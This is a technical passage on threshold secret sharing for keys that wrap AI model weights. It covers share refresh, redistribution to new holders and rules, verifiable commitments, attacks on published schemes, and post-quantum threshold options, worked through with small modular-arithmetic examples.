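Refreshing can't lower the threshold. To turn the parabola back into a line, the x² terms in the contributions would have to add up to −5x², and nobody knows that the coefficient is 5. Random contributions would cancel the term one time in 97 in this example, and almost never with numbers of the size used in practice. The holders could work out the coefficient together and publish it, but then any two shares from that parabola would give the key, including shares held by people who have since left. An organisation that wants a lower threshold should use redistribution. In the scheme of He and colleagues, too, the threshold can stay the same or rise from one period to the next, but it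 can't fall.

### Attacks on early schemes

A refresh is worthless if an attacker can work out how much somebody else's share has changed. Several published schemes allowed exactly that.

Most of them were attempts to avoid commitments. The usual commitments are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard, and some cryptographers wanted a refresh that would withstand unlimited computing power. In a scheme by Stinson and Wei, the key is the value at (0, 0) of a symmetric polynomial, one where f(x, y) = f(y, x). Holder *i* gets the whole polynomial f(x, i). Any two holders can then check their shares against each other, because holder 1's polynomial at 2 must equal holder 2's at 1. Recovering the key uses only the value of each holder's polynomial at x = 0.

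During a refresh, each holder broadcasts their contribution polynomial with y set to 0, to prove that it is zero at the origin. But since x and y are interchangeable, the broadcast's value at *i* is also the change in the important part of holder *i*'s share. In the toy example, this would mean publishing 33x. Someone who left with holder 3's old share, 72, could add 33 × 3 = 99 modulo 97 to get the new share, 74.

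D'Arco and Stinson found this attack and proposed two repairs. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) showed in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* that neither worked. One repair gave up the symmetry and gave each holder two polynomials, but the broadcast still revealed the change in one of them, which is enough for the attack. The other dropped the broadcast and had each holder keep a running total of past updates for checking. An attacker who breaks into a device once, after any number of refreshes, can use this total to undo them all and recover the holder's original share. Refreshing therefore doesn't stop an attacker from collecting original shares over many years.

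Nikov and colleagues repaired the scheme by multiplying each random contribution by (x + y). The product is always zero at the origin, so the holders don't need to broadcast a proof, and it is still symmetric, so they don't need a running total. But the random polynomials must be one degree lower, so a smaller group of colluding holders can reconstruct them. A 3-of-5 scheme is therefore safe against one compromised holder instead of two.

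A developer that uses ElGamal to decrypt the weight key already relies on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so it gains little from a refresh that avoids such assumptions. It can use commitments instead and keep the threshold's full protection.

*On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov and Nikova, 2005) also describes an attack on the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues. Under a 3-of-5 rule, suppose the attacker controls two current holders during a refresh and has one leaver's old share. The two holders' devices give the attacker two points on the total update curve, which is a parabola that passes through the origin. Three points determine a parabola, so the attacker can compute the leaver's update and bring the old share up to date.

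Whether this attack breaks the scheme depends on how one counts compromised holders. Nikov and Nikova count a holder compromised during the refresh in only one of the two adjacent periods, while Herzberg and colleagues count that holder in both, which puts this attacker over the limit. The stricter count makes more sense for an organisation, because the two devices still hold their old shares during the refresh, and those shares and the leaver's already make a quorum. A leaver's share remains dangerous until everyone has finished the refresh and destroyed the old data.

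### How often to refresh

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per year of copying each of five holders' shares, the thefts are independent, and the attacker always loses access before the next refresh. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker's chance of getting three matching shares within five years is as follows.

| Refresh | Chance of losing the key in five years |
|---|---|
| Never | 33% |
| Yearly | 4% |
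| Quarterly | 0.3% |
| Weekly | 0.002% |

The true figures would be worse, because thefts are rarely independent. If all five holders install the same malicious software update, the attacker gets every share within a day, and no refresh schedule helps. The table also ignores thefts during a refresh, which count in both the period before and the period after. Nikov and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the key is safe only if the attacker steals fewer shares than the threshold over any two consecutive periods. An organisation that refreshes weekly should therefore assume that the attacker has two weeks to collect enough shares.

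Frequent refreshes take little computation, but they require the holders to take part. Anyone whose device is offline is left with an outdated share and needs it rebuilt, and each refresh can fail if too few holders finish it. Protocols that handle offline devices exist but are more complicated. If the holders are a handful of employees, refreshing every quarter and after each departure or lost device seems a reasonable compromise. Weekly refreshes make more sense when the holders are servers.

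A refresh can also interfere with signing that is already under way. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) describes how a group can sign jointly under ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, and refresh its key shares by adding shares of zero. Before signing, the group prepares shares of a one-time random number. If a holder's key share changes between that preparation and the signature, the signature may fail. Kao lists this as an open problem, along with keeping the service available during a refresh and ensuring that everyone agrees which shares are current.

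Kao also recommends a "key refresh" after a procedure for identifying who is sabotaging signatures. In one version of the procedure, every signer in the group sends their key share to an auditor. New shares alone would not fix that exposure, because the auditor has seen a full quorum of the old ones.

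## Moving the key to new holders or a new approval rule

A refresh can't lower the threshold or turn a 2-of-3 rule into one that requires approval from two departments. Desmedt and Jajodia give the example of an organisation that decides by majority, as the United Nations might. If five members hold a key under a 3-of-5 rule and four more join, a majority rises from three to five, and the newcomers need shares of a key that nobody has in one piece. Their 1997 protocol moves a key from one approval rule to almost any other without ever assembling it, whether the holders are new, the same or a mixture.

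### The protocol

A quorum of the old holders does all the sending. In outline:

1. Each member of the old quorum treats their own share as if it were a key, and splits it among the new holders under the new approval rule. The pieces are *subshares*. The member sends each new holder one subshare over a private channel.
2. Each new holder takes the subshares they received, multiplies them by the numbers the old quorum would have used to recover the key, and adds the results. The total is that person's new share.
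3. The old holders erase their old shares and the subshares they made. It is enough if so many of them do this that no old quorum survives.

The old quorum's multipliers are public, so each new holder can do step 2 alone.

### From 2-of-3 to 3-of-5

Take the toy example again, with its key of 42 and its 2-of-3 shares of 52, 62 and 72. Suppose the organisation wants five new holders, any three of whom can use the key. Old holders 1 and 2 will do the work. The new threshold is three, so each of them needs a parabola that equals their own share at x = 0, with the other two coefficients chosen at random:

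old holder 1: 52 + 3x + 5x²

old holder 2: 62 + 8x + 2x²

Holders 1 and 2 each send every new holder a subshare, which is the value of the sender's polynomial at the new holder's position. To recover the key, holders 1 and 2 would double the first share and subtract the second, so each new holder does the same with the two subshares.

| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 | New holder 5 |
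|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From old holder 1 | 60 | 78 | 9 | 47 | 95 |
| From old holder 2 | 72 | 86 | 7 | 29 | 55 |
| New share (modulo 97) | 48 | 70 | 11 | 65 | 38 |

Doubling the first parabola and subtracting the second gives 42 − 2x + 8x². The five new shares are its values at 1 to 5 modulo 97, which are 48, 70, 11, 65 and 38. New holders 1, 2 and 3 use multipliers 3, −3 and 1 to get 3·48 − 3·70 + 11 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97. Holders 3, 4 and 5 use multipliers 10, −15 and 6 to get 10·11 − 15·65 + 6·38 = −637, which is also 42 modulo 97. Two new holders have only two points on the parabola, which are consistent with every possible key.

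Old holder 3 took no part. As after a refresh, that person's old share, 72, does not work with the new shares but still works with an old share of 52 or 62, which is why step 3 is important.

The same steps can lower a threshold, because the old holders choose the new curves from scratch. If new holders 1, 2 and 3 later want a 2-of-n rule, they can split their shares with straight lines, say 48 + 5x, 70 + 4x and 11 + 9x. Multiplying these by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results gives the line 42 + 12x, and any two of its points recover 42.

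### Why the new shares give the old key

The first three columns of the table above are enough to show why. The table below repeats them and adds a column that combines each row using the multipliers of new holders 1, 2 and 3.

| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | Row combined with 3, −3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From old holder 1 | 60 | 78 | 9 | 52 |
| From old holder 2 | 72 | 86 | 7 | 62 |
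| Column combined with 2, −1 | 48 | 70 | 11 | 42 |

Combining the entries in each row gives back an old share, because old holder 1 split 52 so that these three people could recover it, and old holder 2 did the same with 62. Combining 52 and 62 with the old multipliers then gives 42. Combining the entries in each column first gives the new shares, and combining those with the new multipliers also gives 42. The results match because both orders add up the same six products. For example, the 60 in the corner is multiplied by 3 × 2 = 6 either way.

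In symbols, let *k* be the key, sᵢ the share of old holder *i*, and wᵢ that holder's multiplier. Let sᵢⱼ be the subshare that old holder *i* sends to new holder *j*, and let vⱼ be new holder *j*'s multiplier in some new quorum. The old quorum can recover the key, and the new quorum can recover each old share, so

k = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ  and  sᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ sᵢⱼ.

Putting the second formula into the first, and then swapping the order of the two sums, gives

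k = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ sᵢⱼ = Σⱼ vⱼ Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢⱼ = Σⱼ vⱼ tⱼ,

where tⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢⱼ is exactly what new holder *j* computed in step 2. The last sum is how the new quorum recovers a key from the shares tⱼ, and the answer is *k*. Since the argument works for every new quorum, all of them recover the same key. *Monadring* (2024), a design for a blockchain consensus protocol, puts the same idea as a change from holding the rows of a grid to holding its columns.

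The grid also shows why the old holders must erase the subshares as well as the shares. Desmedt and Jajodia point out that each subshare is both a piece of an old holder's share under the new rule and a piece of a new holder's share under the old rule. If old holders 1 and 2 keep the subshares they sent to new holder 4, which are 47 and 29, they can compute holder 4's new share as 2·47 − 29 = 65.

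People who form a quorum under neither rule learn nothing about the key, even if they pool everything they saw during the move. Desmedt and Jajodia state this as a corollary and leave out the proof, but the toy numbers illustrate it. Suppose that during the 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 move, an attacker controls old holder 1 and new holders 1 and 2. The attacker knows one old share, 52, and the two subshares that old holder 2 sent them, 72 and 86. Old holder 2 used a parabola, and two points on a parabola do not narrow down its height at x = 0. Old holder 2's share could therefore be any number from 0 to 96, and so could the key.

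### Moving to a different kind of rule

The new rule doesn't have to be a threshold. Suppose a developer wants every use of the key to need approval from two of four security staff and one of two oversight committee members. As with the two-team rule earlier, a person who knew the key could write it as a sum, such as 42 = 10 + 32, share 10 among the security staff under a 2-of-4 rule, and give 32 to each committee member.

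The old holders don't know the key, so they can't split it into 10 and 32, but each can split their own share in the same pattern. Old holder 1 writes 52 = 30 + 22 and shares the 30 using the line 30 + 2x. Old holder 2 writes 62 = 50 + 12 and shares the 50 using the line 50 + 7x. Each committee member gets both the 22 and the 12.

| | Security 1 | Security 2 | Security 3 | Security 4 | Each committee member |
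|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From old holder 1 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 22 |
| From old holder 2 | 57 | 64 | 71 | 78 | 12 |
| New share (modulo 97) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 95 | 32 |

Each of the six people again doubles their first number and subtracts the second. For the fourth security officer this gives 76 − 78 = −2, or 95. The security shares lie on the line 10 − 3x, so the first two officers can compute 2·7 − 4 = 10, and adding a committee member's 32 gives the key, 42. The four security officers together can find only the 10, which is consistent with every possible key because the split into 30 and 22 was random.

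Such a rule counts shares rather than people. If someone sits on the committee and also works in security, that person and one colleague can open the key, although the developer may have expected the rule to require three people. The two committee members also hold the same committee share, so in threshold decryption they would send identical results. Those results don't show which of them approved, so an organisation that wants to know must have their devices sign what they send.

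### Why linear schemes are enough

The proof used only addition and multiplication by public numbers, and a linear scheme needs no other operations to recover a key. *New results in Share Conversion, with applications to evolving access structures*, by Ben David, Narayanan and colleagues, gives the usual definition of a linear scheme. Whoever sets up the scheme lists the key followed by random numbers. Each share combines the entries on the list in a fixed, publicly known way. A group is a quorum if some combination of its shares cancels all the random numbers and leaves the key.

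For the committee rule, the list is (key, committee part, slope), which in the example is (42, 32, −3). Security officer *j* holds key − part + j × slope, and a committee member holds the part. Officers 1 and 2 compute 2 × (key − part + slope) − (key − part + 2 × slope), which equals key − part, and adding the committee member's part gives the key. These patterns can be published safely because the secrecy depends on the list.

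Desmedt and Jajodia state the condition more abstractly. The order of addition must not change the total, and applying the old multipliers and then the new ones must give the same result as applying the new ones first. Both hold automatically when everyone calculates modulo the same public prime. The old and new rules can otherwise use quite different linear schemes, as in the move above from one line to a sum of two parts.

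If a share consists of several numbers, the old holder splits each number separately, so a holder with two numbers sends six to a recipient who will hold three. Complicated rules often need several numbers per holder. Desmedt and Jajodia show that their protocol covers a general scheme by Benaloh and Leichter, which builds shares for approval rules other than plain thresholds, but the shares can grow quickly. Writing 3-of-5 as a list of its ten possible quorums, and splitting the key separately for each, would leave every holder with six numbers instead of the one in Shamir's scheme. An administrator who wants an unusual rule should look for a compact way to write it, such as the sum of two thresholds above.

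### What the protocol needs in practice

Every new holder has to combine subshares from the same old quorum. Suppose old holder 3 also sends subshares, using 72 + x + x², and new holder 3 combines those from old holders 2 and 3. Their multipliers are 3 and −2, and the subshares are 7 and 84, so the result is 3·7 − 2·84 = −147, which is 47 mod 97 instead of 11. That is a valid share of 42, but on a different parabola from the other new holders' shares. When new holders 1, 2 and 3 try to recover the key, they get 3·48 − 3·70 + 47 = −19, or 78 instead of 42. Someone must therefore choose the old quorum before the new holders combine anything, and if a member drops out, all the new holders must switch to the replacement together.

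The channels have to be private. An eavesdropper who reads what both old holders send to three of the new ones can recover 52 and 62, and from them the key. An attacker can also record encrypted messages and decrypt them after stealing a new holder's device, so devices should encrypt the messages with temporary keys that they delete afterwards.

Desmedt and Jajodia's basic protocol also requires the members of the old quorum to be honest. Wong and Wing's *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (2001) adapts the protocol to Shamir's scheme and adds checks, because one false subshare is enough to spoil the new shares.

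If the old threshold is *m* and there are *n′* new holders, the protocol sends *m* × *n′* subshares. The move from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 takes 10 subshares. Replacing the holders of a 3-of-5 key with five other people takes 15, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes each. People who stay on as holders send one subshare to themselves, so the number sent between people is often lower.

Martin, Safavi-Naini and Wang (1999), in *Bounds and techniques for efficient redistribution of secret shares*, worked out how much of this traffic is unavoidable. According to Martin (2005), in *Dynamic access policies for unconditionally secure secret sharing schemes*, they sorted protocols into six classes. For two of the classes, the minimum total is at least the size of the smallest old quorum or the number of new holders, whichever is larger, and at most the product of the two. For the 15-subshare move, that puts the minimum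 between 5 and 15 key-sized numbers. In the class that needs the least traffic, the total is the size of the smallest new quorum, which would be three.

These savings would interest someone running thousands of servers, but for a few employees they amount to a few hundred bytes. Coordinating three people's approvals will take far more effort than sending the data. The bounds also assume that insiders follow the protocol. Martin listed the efficiency of redistribution without this assumption as an open problem.

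### Which keys suit it

Redistribution works well for any key that is a number modulo a publicly known prime. Such keys include the private keys of ElGamal and of DSS, an older US signature standard. Holders can also treat an ordinary symmetric key as a number and share it modulo a slightly larger prime. The shares stay the same length no matter how often the key moves.

Redistribution is harder with RSA, another widely used public-key method, because its private exponent wraps around at a number that must stay secret. Anyone who knows that number can compute the private key, so the holders can't reduce their results modulo it, as they did modulo 97 in the toy example. They have to use ordinary whole numbers, where a random number hides a share only if it is much larger than the share. Desmedt and Jajodia found a way to do this that leaks almost nothing, but each redistribution multiplies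 the length of the shares. If the length doubled each time, for example, a 384-byte share would grow to about 393 kilobytes after ten redistributions and 403 megabytes after twenty. They called this a memory effect and left open whether anyone could avoid it for RSA. A developer who is choosing a wrapping key from scratch can choose another type.

The choice is harder for a developer who wants protection against quantum computers. The leading candidates are *lattice-based* schemes, which include the ML-DSA standard for signatures and the ML-KEM standard for exchanging keys. Their modulus is public, so RSA's problem doesn't arise in the same form. But a lattice private key is a long list of small numbers, and the scheme works only while certain other quantities stay small too. Shamir's shares and multipliers are spread over the whole range of the modulus. In the toy example, the multiplier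 3/2 became 50 modulo 97. Multiplying by numbers like that enlarges the small random errors in lattice encryption until the holders can't read the result.

One response is to keep Shamir's scheme and hide the large values with extra masking. Kao does this for ML-DSA, and the formulas for adding up shares carry over directly. Another is to use *short* shares, which are small numbers that the holders combine using only small multipliers. The simplest way to make them is to write the key as a sum of parts and give each part to several holders. For 3-of-5 there are ten parts, one for each group of three holders, and each holder gets the six parts for the groups they are in. Any three holders together have all ten parts, and any two are missing one. Celi, del Pino and colleagues use this method in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* to split an existing ML-DSA key among up to six holders while keeping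 its public key.

The number of parts grows very quickly with group size. In *Hermine*, Borin, Celi and colleagues (2026) put the storage at up to a terabyte per holder in their comparison of groups of up to 32. Their own signature scheme repeatedly splits the group in half, which cuts this to about a megabyte and supports up to 64 signers. It also supports refresh, but only with a trusted party that sends every holder an update without rebuilding the key. Borin and colleagues allow only a limited number of refreshes, presumably because the short shares grow as updates are added to them. Shares would also grow in Desmedt and Jajodia's step 2, which adds subshares together. Short shares also leak a little about the key, and Borin and colleagues needed a detailed analysis to show that the leak is tolerable.

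Those are signature schemes, but a wrapping key has to decrypt. The closest match is *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026), in which a quorum jointly decrypts a random key that somebody encrypted to the group's public key. That random key could encrypt a weight key. According to the paper, the scheme supports a threshold of at most 32, at most 44 holders, and about 33 million decryptions. A developer who unlocked a model once a minute would reach the decryption limit in 64 years.

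Other lattice schemes have tighter signature caps. *TALUS* (2026), another design for joint ML-DSA signing, limits each key to roughly 8,000 or 16,000 signatures, depending on the security level, because every signature leaks a little information about the private key. Only generating a new key resets the count, because the earlier signatures still reveal information about the old key after its shares are redistributed.

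A less elegant option avoids these difficulties. A device can regenerate an ML-KEM private key from 64 random bytes. Because those bytes are ordinary numbers, the holders can share them with Shamir's scheme and redistribute the shares as often as they like. However, a quorum has to assemble the key on one machine to use it, as in Shamir's example of the cheque-signing company. That may be acceptable for a wrapping key that the organisation uses rarely and inside protected hardware.

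### Changing the rule without private messages

Private channels between individual holders are inconvenient, so cryptographers have looked for ways to do without them. Zhang, Chee and colleagues (2012) sort the methods for changing a threshold into three types. Redistribution needs private channels, while the other two types rely on public broadcasts or on updates that each holder makes alone.

The simplest broadcast is to publish the leaver's share. If the fifth holder of a 3-of-5 key leaves and everyone learns that share, any two of the other four can combine it with their own, so the rule becomes 2-of-4. The key doesn't change and nobody needs a private message, but the organisation now requires only two approvals instead of three, and a thief needs to steal only two shares.

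Changing the shares by broadcast is a problem when a holder leaves but the threshold stays at three. Martin states a general rule for schemes that don't rely on unproven mathematical assumptions. If a group could open the secret before the change and must not be able to afterwards, the secret itself has to change, because the group still has its old shares and no public message can take them away. Going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-4 falls under this rule, because the leaver and two colleagues used to be a quorum. Redistribution can keep the same key only because it assumes that the old holders erase their shares, whereas the rule assumes they still have them. Anyone who doesn't trust the erasure has to change the wrapping key, whatever protocol they use.

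Schemes for *disenrolment*, the removal of a holder by broadcast, prepare the replacement keys in advance. Martin describes a method that Blakley and colleagues published in 1992, in which each holder of a share in a 3-of-5 key also receives a share of a second key under a 4-of-5 rule and of a third under a 5-of-5 rule. When somebody leaves, a dealer publishes that person's share of the second key, and the organisation rewraps its weight keys under that key. Any three of the four remaining holders can then recover it, so the rule becomes 3-of-4. After another departure, the dealer publishes both leavers' shares of the third key, and the rule becomes 3-of-3.

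Blakley and colleagues proved that each holder must store at least one more key-sized number than the number of departures allowed, so the method's three shares for two departures are the minimum. *Updating the Parameters of a Threshold Scheme by Minimal Broadcast* (Barwick, Jackson and Martin, 2005) studies how small the broadcast can be. If the planners know in advance that exactly one holder will leave and the threshold will stay the same, it is enough for each holder to store two key-sized numbers and for the broadcast to contain one.

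In other variants, the dealer prepares for changes in advance. The dealer can give every holder a share for every rule the organisation might want, and later announce which one applies. Or the dealer can give each holder a few spare encryption keys, and later broadcast new shares encrypted under them. Martin notes that the first can require enormous shares and the second large broadcasts. A more basic problem for an employer is that nobody can give a share in advance to a person the company has yet to hire. All of these schemes also need a dealer who can work out the shares it publishes, the same drawback as in the refresh scheme of He and colleagues.

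Updates that holders make alone are even less suitable for this purpose. Martin mentions a 2004 proposal by Steinfeld and colleagues for raising a threshold without the dealer's help, and comments that its level of security "is not entirely clear". In *An Efficient Method for Realizing Contractions of Access Structures in Cloud Storage* (Feng and Zhang, 2023), servers that are closing down send their shares to all the rest. Each remaining server combines these with its own share, without needing more storage or communicating with the other remaining servers. But the remaining members of any old quorum can still recover the secret without the departed ones, so closing two servers under a 3-of-5 rule leaves a 1-of-3 rule. Feng and Zhang had in mind customer data that loses value over time. Model weights may lose value over time too, but staff departures probably don't make them less valuable.

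*Evolving* schemes are designed to add new holders without changing existing shares, even though the dealer doesn't know how many people will eventually join. According to Ben David and colleagues, the first general construction, by Komargodski and colleagues, gives the *t*-th person to join a share of 2^(*t* − 1) bits for each bit of the secret. The thirtieth holder of a 256-bit key would therefore need about 17 gigabytes. Shares are much smaller when the threshold is fixed. Francati, Giammusso and Venturi's *Beyond the Linear Barrier* (2026) gives a construction that keeps shares small even when the threshold changes with every arrival, but it needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for everyday use.

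*Secret sharing with additive access structures from correlated random variables* (2026) lets a dealer add new quorums using only public messages, provided that the dealer and the holders start with related random data. It too can only add quorums. The evolving schemes that Komargodski and colleagues defined have the same limit, because holders can join but not leave, and any group that could once open the secret can always open it. A company could use such a scheme to add a sixth holder without involving the other five, but it would still need redistribution or a new wrapping key when one of them left.

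## Checking that the new shares are correct

With the basic protocol, new holders can't tell whether they have received shares of the right key. In the earlier move from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5, suppose old holder 2 splits 63 among the new holders instead of the true share, 62. The new shares come out as 47, 69, 10, 64 and 37. They lie on a parabola, and any three of them give the same key, but that key is 2·52 − 63 = 41 instead of 42. The organisation may not notice until it next tries to unlock a model, and by then the old holders may have erased the shares needed to correct the error.

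Old holder 2 would still know the size of the error in the key. If the error were a random 256-bit number instead of 1, nobody else could correct it once the old shares were gone, so a disgruntled departing holder could demand payment for the correction.

### Feldman's commitments

Paul Feldman's 1987 method lets people check the shares they receive without learning the secret. Whoever splits the secret also publishes a commitment to each number in the formula for the curve. The commitment to a number *s* is a fixed public base raised to the power *s*, modulo a large prime. Computing it is easy, but recovering *s* from it, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible with numbers of the size used in practice.

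The toy example uses base 16 and prime 389. The powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-97 arithmetic as the shares. The commitment to the key, 42, is 16⁴² mod 389 = 25. The commitments to the old shares 52 and 62 are 343 and 178.

Old holder 1 splits 52 using the parabola 52 + 3x + 5x², and publishes 343, 206 and 221 as commitments to 52, 3 and 5. New holder 2 privately receives the subshare 78, which should equal 52 + 3·2 + 5·4. Multiplying powers of 16 adds their exponents, so new holder 2 can do the same sum on the commitments:

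343 · 206² · 221⁴ = 129 (modulo 389)

New holder 2 also computes 16⁷⁸, which is 129 too, so the subshare is right. A false subshare of 79 would give 119.

The check works only if all the new holders see the same commitments. Otherwise a dishonest old holder could use a different curve for each of them, with commitments to match. In *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, Wong, Wang and Wing therefore assume a reliable broadcast channel, which delivers the same messages to everyone. A few employees could get much the same assurance by reading out a short hash of the published values on a call.

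Feldman's commitments hide the key only while discrete logarithms stay hard to compute. As with refreshing, this adds no weakness if the wrapping key is an ElGamal key. But some developers choose a symmetric wrapping key, or share the random bytes behind an ML-KEM key, to be safe from quantum computers. Publishing Feldman commitments to that secret would remove this protection, because an attacker could save the commitments and compute the secret years later.

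Pedersen's alternative mixes a second random number into each commitment, which hides the secret perfectly, but someone who could compute discrete logarithms could pass off a false number as the committed one. Schultz (2007) points out in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* that no commitment can both hide the secret perfectly and make such cheating impossible. Pedersen's scheme seems better for a key that must stay secret for many years, because an attacker could try to uncover the key at any time in those years but would have to cheat on the day of the redistribution. The subshares would also need quantum-resistant encryption in transit.

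### What Feldman's check misses

Wong and Wing showed that a check like Feldman's is necessary but not sufficient to protect Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol from dishonest old holders. Desmedt and Jajodia had expected it to be enough.

Suppose old holder 2 splits 63 using 63 + 8x + 2x² and publishes the matching commitments 125, 13 and 256. New holder 1 receives 73. Both 16⁷³ and 125 · 13 · 256 equal 159, so the check passes, as it does for the other four new holders. The check proves that old holder 2 split some number consistently, but not that the number was old holder 2's share.

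Wong and Wing therefore set two conditions:

- *Subshares valid*: any new quorum can combine the subshares from an old holder to recover the number that the holder split.
- *Shares valid*: the numbers that the old quorum split, combined with the usual multipliers, give the key.

The earlier proof combined these two formulas to show that the new shares recover the old key, but it assumed the second formula without proving it.

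New holders can check the second condition if they have a commitment to the key. The key should be twice the first share minus the second, so twice the first share should equal the key plus the second share. In commitments, the square of the first should equal the product of the other two:

343² = 171 and 25 · 178 = 171

If old holder 2 splits 63, the right-hand side becomes 25 · 125 = 13, and the check fails.

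The full protocol, in the version by Wong and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. Each member of the old quorum splits their share and privately sends the subshares, as in the basic protocol.
2. Each member publishes commitments to their share and to the other coefficients of their curve, along with the commitment to the key.
3. Each new holder checks every subshare against its sender's commitments, then checks the commitments to the old shares against the commitment to the key. The new holder announces "commit" if everything matches and "abort" if anything doesn't.
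4. If all the new holders announce "commit", they compute their new shares and store them with the commitment to the key, which they will need for the next redistribution. Otherwise they stop.

When a key moves from one 3-of-5 group to another, a new holder's checks require nine exponentiations by the paper's count. A phone can do these in well under a second.

The second check tests only the total. If old holders 1 and 2 conspired to split 53 and 64, the check would pass, because 2·53 − 64 = 42. This would do no harm, since the new shares would still be shares of 42.

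Wong and colleagues found the same gap in a scheme by Frankel and colleagues for refreshing and redistributing RSA keys. In that scheme, the holders check each other against values they saw in the previous round. This works while the group stays the same, but newcomers did not see those values, so a dishonest old holder can give them false ones.

Wong and colleagues also prove that an attacker with one share too few under the old rule, and one too few under the new rule, cannot determine the key. The proof leaves out the subshares and commitments, which an attacker inside both groups would also see.

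### Where newcomers get the commitment to the key

The checks are reliable only if the newcomers have the right commitment to the key. In the toy example, suppose old holder 2 splits 63 and also tells the newcomers that the commitment to the key is 269, which is really the commitment to 41. Then 269 · 125 = 171, which matches 343², and both checks pass.

In the protocol of Wong and colleagues, every member of the old quorum broadcasts the commitment. Wong and colleagues assume that the number of dishonest old holders is below the threshold. Any quorum then includes at least one honest person, so a value that all its members agree on is correct. Here old holder 1 would broadcast 25, and the newcomers would notice the conflict with 269.

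With an ElGamal wrapping key, newcomers don't need to ask the old holders for the commitment to the key, because it is the public key, which is 25 in the toy example. Every system that encrypts new weight keys already has a copy, and redistribution never changes it. A newcomer could fetch it from two or three systems run by different teams, so that one insider could not substitute a false one. *Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for generating and resharing keys, takes a similar approach. Its check on a resharing outputs the overall public key and a public value for each new holder's share. An organisation can compare that public key with the one it already uses.

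A symmetric wrapping key has no public half, so the organisation must record a commitment when it first splits the key. PIVOT, Sharma and Srivastava's design for a long-lived key service, uses a fuller record. For each period, the servers sign a certificate containing commitments to all the coefficients of the current curve, from which anyone can compute the commitment to any holder's share. For the old line in the toy example, 42 + 10x, Feldman-style commitments to the two coefficients would be 25 and 216, and old holder 2's share must have the commitment 25 · 216² = 178. The signatures are useful only if enough people sign. If at least a quorum signs, and fewer than a quorum are dishonest, at least one honest person has vouched for the record.

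### When old holders disagree

If the old holders broadcast different commitments to the key, the newcomers know that somebody is lying, but not who. They can't pick the correct commitment by majority vote, because under a 3-of-5 rule, two of the three old holders taking part may be dishonest and would outvote the third.

Wong and colleagues have the newcomers start again with a different old quorum until everything matches. In the worst case, one fewer old holder than the threshold is dishonest, and the newcomers try every quorum containing a dishonest person before they find one without. For an *m*-of-*n* rule, the number of restarts is at most

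C(n, m) − C(n − m + 1, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* people out of *n*. The first term counts all the quorums, and the second counts those made up entirely of honest holders.

| Old rule | Possible quorums | Quorums with nobody dishonest | Restarts in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 3-of-7 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 5-of-9 | 126 | 1 | 125 |
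| 10-of-19 | 92,378 | 1 | 92,377 |

Nine restarts would be tedious but possible for five employees. Completing the number needed for 19 holders would not be feasible if people have to approve each attempt.

Commitments to the individual shares avoid most of this. If the record gives 178 for old holder 2, and old holder 2 publishes 125, the newcomers know whose number is wrong. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes* considers having every holder keep the commitments to all the shares, but chooses the single commitment to the key because it takes less space and computation. With five holders, that choice saves each holder only about 130 bytes, so a developer should keep all the share commitments. Newcomers can't rely only on the old holders for the record, though, because dishonest holders can lie about it too.

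PIVOT also ties each old server to its recorded share. Its commitments contain random numbers, as Pedersen's do, so two commitments to the same number look different and newcomers can't just compare them. Each old server must therefore attach a *zero-knowledge proof* that the number it is splitting equals its certified share times its multiplier. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the toy example, old holder 1 would split 2·52 = 104, or 7 modulo 97, and old holder 2 would split −62, or 35. Each newcomer would then only have to add its subshares, since 7 + 35 = 42.

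Sharma and Srivastava justify the proof with Wong and Wing's 2001 argument that, without it, an old server could change the key by distributing a consistent polynomial that starts from an unrelated number. The proof checks each server separately, so a failure identifies one server, and the new group can choose another old quorum without that server.

### Dishonest newcomers

The protocol of Wong and colleagues assumes that every new holder is honest. They defend this by saying that the protocol is meant to detect cheating by the old holders. Schultz calls the assumption unrealistic, because an attacker may compromise any of the networked machines taking part. He also objects that the number of restarts can grow exponentially, because the new holders can't tell who sent the bad values.

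The first objection matters more to a small company. Since everyone must announce "commit", a single newcomer can block the change by announcing "abort". The old shares still work, so the company loses time but keeps the key. It may struggle to work out what happened, because the newcomer may say that an old holder sent a false subshare, the old holder may deny it, and only those two have seen the number. A newcomer can also announce "commit" and then throw the share away. No check on commitments can detect that, and the company would have one fewer spare share than it thinks.

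Later work relaxes this assumption. *An extended verifiable secret redistribution protocol for archival systems* (Gupta and Gopinath, 2006) extends the protocol so that only a majority of the new holders must be trustworthy. Schultz's own protocol tolerates dishonest holders in both groups and replaces the exponential number of restarts with a polynomial amount of communication. It also has an optional method for a recipient to prove to everyone that a message was false without revealing anything secret. But it needs 3*t* + 1 holders to tolerate *t* dishonest ones, because it makes no assumption about how quickly messages arrive. A group that wants to tolerate two dishonest holders therefore needs a 3-of-7 rule. Five colleagues who can phone each other may not need protection against delayed messages.

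Desmedt and Morozov (2015), in *Parity Check based redistribution of secret shares*, also criticise the reliance on honest newcomers and on discrete logarithms. Their alternative withstands attackers with unlimited computing power when at most *t* of 3*t* + 1 parties cheat. It would suit a symmetric wrapping key better than an ElGamal key.

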